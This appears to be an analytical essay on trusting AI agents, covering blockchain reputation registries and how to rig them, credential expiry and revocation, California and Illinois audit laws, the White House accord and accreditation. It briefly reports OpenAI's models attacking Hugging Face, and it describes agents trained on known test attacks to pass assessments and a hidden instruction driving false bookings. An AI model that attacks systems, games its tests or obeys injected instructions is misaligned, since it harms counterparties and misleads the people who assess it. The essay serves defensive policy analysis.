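A reputation score relies on many reviewers instead of a few auditors. The largest test of this idea for agents so far uses Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for three registries on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description. The reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

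The validation registry would give an agent's owner or operator considerable control, because they request each check and name the validator. The validator returns a score from 0 to 100. Ethereum leaves penalties for bad validators to other systems. A verifier that doesn't know the validator would therefore have little reason to trust a high score.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on the main networks, so they studied identities and feedback.

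| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
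| Median cost of submitting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), a separate study of Ethereum, likewise describes adoption as "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". The number of agents a directory lists is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone uses it.

Anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can submit feedback, without proof of having dealt with the agent. The owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Ethereum acknowledges that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation and expects others to build systems that filter reviewers. One published version of the standard requires the agent to authorise each reviewer, but the contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied do not. Authorisation would make it harder for strangers to sabotage an agent but would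 also let the agent choose its reviewers.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from a common source. A shared first funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also have one. The largest groups also reviewed many agents with the same scores and labels, which makes automation more likely. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

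The basic score is an average, which makes it easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to a target *t* with a single rating of:

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The contract accepts values from −10^38 to 10^38. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

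Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 helps only a little. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, the attacker can still raise the average to *t* by adding *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) perfect ratings. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 would need 20 perfect ratings to reach 90, at a total cost of about five cents on Base. The median agent needed only one perfect rating.

Even honest entries may not be comparable, because reviewers use the same field for ratings, revenue in dollars and yes-or-no answers. If one reviewer gives an agent 100 out of 100 and another enters 1 to confirm that it was reachable, the average is 50.5.

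Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of feedback, a median instead of an average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence. They also suggest linking reviews to payments, which would stop the cheapest fakes. But an agent's owner could still pay the agent from another wallet, get the money back and lose only the transaction fee. The cost of influence would therefore need to rise with the value at stake, as Xiong and colleagues also recommend.

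*AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent may put an unlimited amount at risk if it turns a global reputation score directly into a payment decision. Its design limits the loss by having agents extend only limited payment capacity to one another. An attacker can't increase the total that honest agents could lose by creating fake identities. If ten honest services each extend €100 to an attacker's group of agents, they can lose at most €1,000, whether the group contains five agents or 5,000.

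Even genuine reviews would support only some claims. A hotel can report whether an agent paid on time, but not whether it deleted a guest's passport number. The hotel may give a perfect rating to an agent that has never faced a prompt injection attack. The booking service could reasonably use reputation to decide whether to ask for a deposit, but it should not treat a high score as evidence that the agent resists prompt injection.

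### When a credential should expire

An expiry date limits how long verifiers can rely on an inaccurate credential if nobody withdraws it. If an agent changes at a random moment and the issuer doesn't notice, a one-year credential will remain in force for another six months on average, and a one-day credential for 12 hours. Web certificate lifetimes have become shorter for similar reasons. Since March 2026, new certificates can last at most 200 days, and the CA/Browser Forum plans to reduce this limit to 47 days by 2029.

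Sharif suggests that credentials last 1 to 24 hours for an agent with a single task, 7 to 30 days for one that works in sessions, and 90 to 365 days for a permanent one. Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes. Such short periods work well for identity and authority because software can renew the credential automatically. But renewal doesn't update a behavioural claim unless the issuer repeats the test. A credential renewed this morning may depend on a test from last year, so the verifier should check the test date as well as the expiry date.

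### How quickly revocation takes effect

A CA revokes a certificate when a problem can't wait for the expiry date. Sharif recommends that verifiers check a certificate's status at every interaction, and that CAs update the status within 60 seconds of a revocation. Courtney and colleagues set a target of five minutes. An agent that makes 10 bookings a minute could make up to 10 more after revocation under the 60-second limit, and up to 50 under the five-minute target.

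The verifier also needs a rule for when it can't get an answer to a status check. Web browsers have often accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise a fault at a CA could block thousands of sites. But this lets an attacker who can block the check keep using a revoked certificate. Sharif instead requires the verifier to reject the request if any check fails. The booking service could follow that rule for large bookings and still accept small ones if they are paid in advance, so that an issuer's outage doesn't stop all bookings.

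Sharif's certificates can also include the address of a "kill switch", through which an authorised person can order the platform to halt an agent. If the switch is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. This protects the agent's counterparties, but someone could stop a well-behaved agent by forcing its switch offline.

### Which changes should end a credential

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity bind together its operator, network address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A change to any of these should at least prompt a check, but not every change calls for a new safety test. The following rules would be reasonable:

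| Change | Identity or authority credential | Behavioural credential |
|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces a signing key | Replace it | Reissue it for the new key without a new test |
| The agent moves to another server with the same software | Update the address | Keep it after confirming the configuration |
| Another company takes over the agent | End it | Suspend it until the issuer confirms what else changed |
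| The operator changes the model or its instructions | Issue one for the new version | End it and test again |
| The operator adds a tool | Update the permissions | Suspend the claims that the tool could affect |
| Researchers discover a new type of attack | Keep it | Suspend the affected claim until a new test |
| The issuer turns out to have skipped the test | Keep it if another issuer made it | End it |

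A new type of attack can make a claim about an agent's behaviour unreliable even when the agent hasn't changed. Issuers therefore need to track new attacks as well as new versions of the agent, and record which tests each agent passed so they know which credentials to suspend.

The agent directories handle changes differently. Under ERC-8004, an owner can transfer an agent's registration or change the description it links to. Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so someone could apparently buy a registration with a good reputation and use it for a different agent. Courtney and colleagues require the registration authority to revoke a registration when it detects that control of the domain has changed. They let reputation carry over between versions under the same owner, which is fair for payment history but risky for claims about how a particular model behaves.

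Their system also requires a new version number and certificate whenever the software changes. A developer tool handles this with one command, without a new safety test. The old version can remain active alongside the new one, with no deadline for retiring it. An operator that changes its model without registering the change may also go unnoticed, because the monitors compare public records and descriptions with the log but don't inspect the running model. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of which software is running to future work.

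When an issuer revokes a credential, it should publish the reason and the date from which the claim was unreliable. If the operator has retired a version of the agent, the booking service doesn't need to review past bookings. If a re-check shows that the agent never resisted prompt injection, the service should review every booking the agent has made since it first presented the credential.

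## Who may audit: state laws, the White House accord and accreditation

A booking service that can't investigate every issuer might prefer to rely on an official list, but governments have only begun to decide who is fit to assess AI systems. Two California laws, one Illinois law and a White House agreement, all from 2026, give partial answers. Accreditation, which industry has long used for other kinds of certificate, is another partial answer.

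CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Senate Bill (SB) 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Illinois' SB 315, which became law in July, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

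| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Auditors who check controls needed for compliance with state law | Auditors who apply for designation | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Six companies |
| Key date | Register by January 2029 | Criteria by January 2028 | Yearly audits from January 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
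| What an auditor must show | Its procedures and a competent team | Expertise, staff and methods | Competence, including work with specialists in frontier model safety | Not specified |
| Conflicts of interest | No interest likely to impair independence; no audits of its own work | No pay tied to the result; no dependence on the assessed company | No financial interest in either direction; no pay tied to the result | "Independent", without a definition |
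| What becomes public | The auditor's registration details | The criteria for designation | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing required |
| Penalty for a false report | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Possible loss of designation | None named for the auditor | None |

### California's register

From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a purchasing agent resists prompt injection would probably not be covered, unless another California law required that resistance. The testing company in the booking example could therefore sell its credentials without registering.

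A registered auditor must file its name, its accreditations, the laws it audits under and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The state publishes these filings, but the auditor may redact trade secrets. A verifier could use them to compare how different auditors justify their tests. However, the law does not require the state to check the justifications, and the register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

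The conflict rules are more detailed. An auditor may not assess a control that it designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit in a position of material responsibility. Its staff may not negotiate a job with the client during the audit, but they may take one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year. Reasonable payment from the client does not count as a conflict, and the client may choose its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did.

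The auditor must give the client a signed report that includes the results, the evidence for them and anything in scope that it failed to assess. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a verifier would have to ask the client for a copy. Licensed accountants can meet the report and independence rules by following their own professional standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The register therefore adds few new constraints for accounting firms, including those that sign SOC 2 reports.

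### Designated verifiers and the problem of free credits

SB 813 is more relevant to the booking service's question, because a designated organisation must be able to assess the risks of an AI system itself. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The state agency in charge has until January 2028 to develop the criteria, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible, and no developer has to hire a designated organisation.

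The agency must also decide when an organisation should lose its designation. It has to consider false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

An assessor's independence may be hard to judge. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. SB 813 allows payment at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the result, so the credits alone might be acceptable. But the agency must also consider whether an assessor depends operationally on the company it assesses. An investigator that needs the company's model to analyze the evidence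 arguably does, and that model could have the same blind spots as the one under investigation.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law generally follows those of California and New York but adds an audit requirement. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit. The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It would not normally cover a company that builds a purchasing agent on a rented model.

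The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a covered developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

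The auditor gets access to the documents it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Its report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The law gives the developer no right to withhold an unfavourable report altogether, whereas OpenAI's agreement with METR would have let the company block some conclusions.

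A developer that skips the audit or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. If the chance of detection were 20%, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $200,000, too little to deter a company that cares only about money from a false statement worth more than that to it. That is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, although bad publicity could cost it much more.

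Federal rules could eventually replace some of these duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can accept compliance with federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent. DLA Piper reports that under a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", the federal government would license verification organisations and large developers would hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

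### Auditing a company is different from testing an agent

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the Illinois law makes developers show that their risk processes "are actually operating as intended". This is a claim about the company's practices. Suppose a developer promises to test every release for a certain risk and have a senior manager approve the results. The auditor finds that all 12 releases were tested and the results approved, so it reports that the developer complied. If the developer's framework set no pass mark, the auditor could reach the same conclusion even if the model had done badly in all 12 tests.

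Such an audit still helps a verifier, because it makes the developer's published test results more likely to come from tests that took place. The Illinois law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. A booking service's software could read these summaries, but 40 false hotel bookings are far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The summaries would also describe only the developer's model, not the tools and instructions that an agent's operator added later.

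### The accord and its first deadlines

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they do not gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
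3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first promise concerns how models behave, but the external auditor assesses the controls. The auditor might run its own attacks or only read the company's monitoring records. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single test method. The companies will develop standards at later meetings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump calls it morally binding.

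The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by the same day. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before setting the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. None of the reported milestones concerns the auditor's qualifications or independence.

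More federal policy may follow. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

### Whether to define independence now

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, says the accord's critical gap is that it defines neither who is qualified to assess a company nor what makes an assessor independent (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She warns that two developers could both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out its worst risks. She wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work.

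Her firm sells such audits, as the article discloses. A rule that demanded accreditation would probably bring Schellman clients and exclude some competitors. She also praises the joint offering from AICPA and AIUC without mentioning that Schellman audits companies for AIUC-1. However, anyone can verify her main objection by reading the accord, which is one page long and lacks the definitions. She concedes that experience in assurance does not automatically qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system.

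The administration's case for leaving the terms open is largely that it prefers cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

There is a good argument for waiting to set test methods in law. If a law had made a list of 5,000 scripted attacks the official test, developers could train their agents to resist those attacks, and assessors would have to keep using the list after attackers had switched to new ones. A narrow definition of a qualified auditor could also reserve the work for accounting firms, even though METR and AISI have published some of the most informative tests. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows for both kinds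 of organisation.

The argument is much weaker for conflicts of interest. It doesn't take a mature science of AI testing to see that an assessor shouldn't own shares in its client or earn more for a favourable result. Illinois banned both without prescribing a test. California likewise put basic independence rules in SB 813 and gave the agency until 2028 to work out the rest, with regular revisions afterwards. The companies that signed the accord could adopt similar conflict rules at their next meeting and leave the choice of tests open.

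### The accreditation chain

Accreditation deals with the question of who checks the checkers by adding another level. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines a certification body's competence and impartiality.
2. The certification body assesses a product, service or company and issues a certificate.
3. A customer who receives the certificate can look up the certification body and see what its accreditation covers.

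Biometric Update's *Certification becoming trust signal for procurement and market positioning* gives the example of the Kantara Initiative, which certifies digital identity services and has UKAS accreditation. Kantara's work follows ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under this standard, a certification body must manage threats to its impartiality and may not design or consult on the products it certifies. Someone who did not carry out the evaluation must make the final decision. The body also needs procedures for handling complaints and withdrawing certificates.

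By contrast, AIUC approves the auditors for its own certificate. A national accreditation body usually has less to gain from any particular certificate, but it still charges the certification bodies it examines. This is less of a problem in a country with only one accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom, because a certification body that fails can't simply apply to a more lenient one at home. Several accreditation bodies compete in the United States.

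Kantara does yearly surveillance audits and can remove its mark from a service that no longer conforms. Its representatives stress that the mark covers a defined service, not the whole company, and can't guarantee that a vendor won't commit fraud or fail. Because they have an interest in promoting certification, this caution is more persuasive than their praise for certification.

### Certificates for management systems

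AI companies may also present a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company runs its AI work. The standard requires the company to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify companies against this standard. These requirements include what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs.

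Neither standard limits how often an agent may fail. One company could require its agent to follow fewer than 0.1% of planted instructions, while another accepts 5%. Both could earn the certificate if they assessed the risk, recorded the decision and kept to their own procedures. The booking service would learn that each company manages its risks in an orderly way, but it would still need each agent's failure rate.

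### Notified bodies in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, outside assessors examine some high-risk systems. A national authority designates each assessor, called a "notified body", and reports the designation to the European Commission. The notified body must be competent and independent of the developer. It examines the developer's technical documents and quality management, and can run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. Its certificate may therefore rest on direct evidence of how the system behaves.

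However, the Act lets developers do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment. It requires assessment by a notified body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that books hotel rooms normally belongs to neither group, so the booking service shouldn't expect it to have a notified body's certificate.

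### What official approval can establish

The *Walbrook AI QI Accord*, a declaration by supporters of accreditation, claims that the existing "quality infrastructure" can ensure that AI is safe, compliant and aligned with society's values. This infrastructure consists of standards, accredited testing and certification, market surveillance, and metrology (the science of measurement). Metrology is the weak part for agents, because resistance to prompt injection has no agreed reference like the weight a laboratory uses to check its scales.

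| Question about an assessor | A register like California's | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it, and where can people complain? | Yes | Yes |
| Are its staff competent? | The law requires it, but not a check in advance | An outside body examines this |
| Does it follow its procedures? | The state may investigate after a complaint | An outside body checks samples of its work |
| Does its test predict how an agent will behave under new attacks? | No | Not by itself |

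An accredited tester can follow its procedure correctly and still pass an unsafe agent, for example if the developer trained the agent on the list of attacks used in the test. An accreditation body that examines only the tester's staff and records would miss this.

The accreditation body could learn more by testing the tester. For example, it could send the tester 20 agents with known weaknesses, mixed with safe agents so that the tester can't succeed by failing them all. Suppose a tester loses its accreditation if it passes more than 5 of the 20 unsafe agents. A tester that normally passes 10% of unsafe agents would keep its accreditation about 99% of the time, while one that passes half of them would keep it about 2% of the time. The accreditation body would need new weaknesses for each round, and the result would still apply only to weaknesses that somebody already knew about.

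### Recourse after a false certificate

Suppose the booking service relies on a false certificate, and a hidden instruction makes the agent place 40 false bookings. At the earlier figure of 100 euros each, the service loses 4,000 euros. None of the three state laws gives the service a specific right to recover the loss from the auditor.

In California, an employee of the service could report a registered auditor through the state's website. The state may investigate and remove the auditor from the register, but must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. Under SB 813, an audit under the bill's standards is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a certificate doesn't automatically protect a developer. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can seek the Act's penalties, and the money goes to a state fund. The Act creates no private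 right to sue but leaves rights under other laws in place.

A service's simplest claim is usually against the agent's operator, because its terms can make the operator liable for the agent's bookings. Suing the issuer is harder without a contract. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had supplied 32 signed copies of a company's balance sheet, knowing that the company would show them to lenders and others. The company was in fact insolvent. New York's highest court held that a lender who wasn't the accountants' client could not sue them for ordinary negligence but could sue for fraud, which could include certifying figures without genuinely believing them.

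Many American courts have since allowed negligence claims by a limited group of people who the accountant knew would rely on the work. An issuer that offers credentials to every website may argue that it had no such group in mind. The verifier would have a better case if the issuer had signed without testing, because the signed credential would prove what the issuer claimed and the absence of test records would support an allegation of fraud.

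European law doesn't guarantee compensation either. In 2017 the EU's highest court considered a German patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved the quality system of a French maker of defective breast implants. The court held that EU law did not generally require a notified body to make surprise inspections or test the implants, but that it had to act on evidence that the implants might not comply. It left the conditions for compensation to national law.

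A lawsuit could easily cost more than the 4,000 euros at stake. A better remedy would be for the issuer to promise in advance to compensate any verifier that relies on a false credential, up to a stated amount. The booking service could require this promise before adding an issuer to its list, and check that the issuer has the money or insurance to pay.
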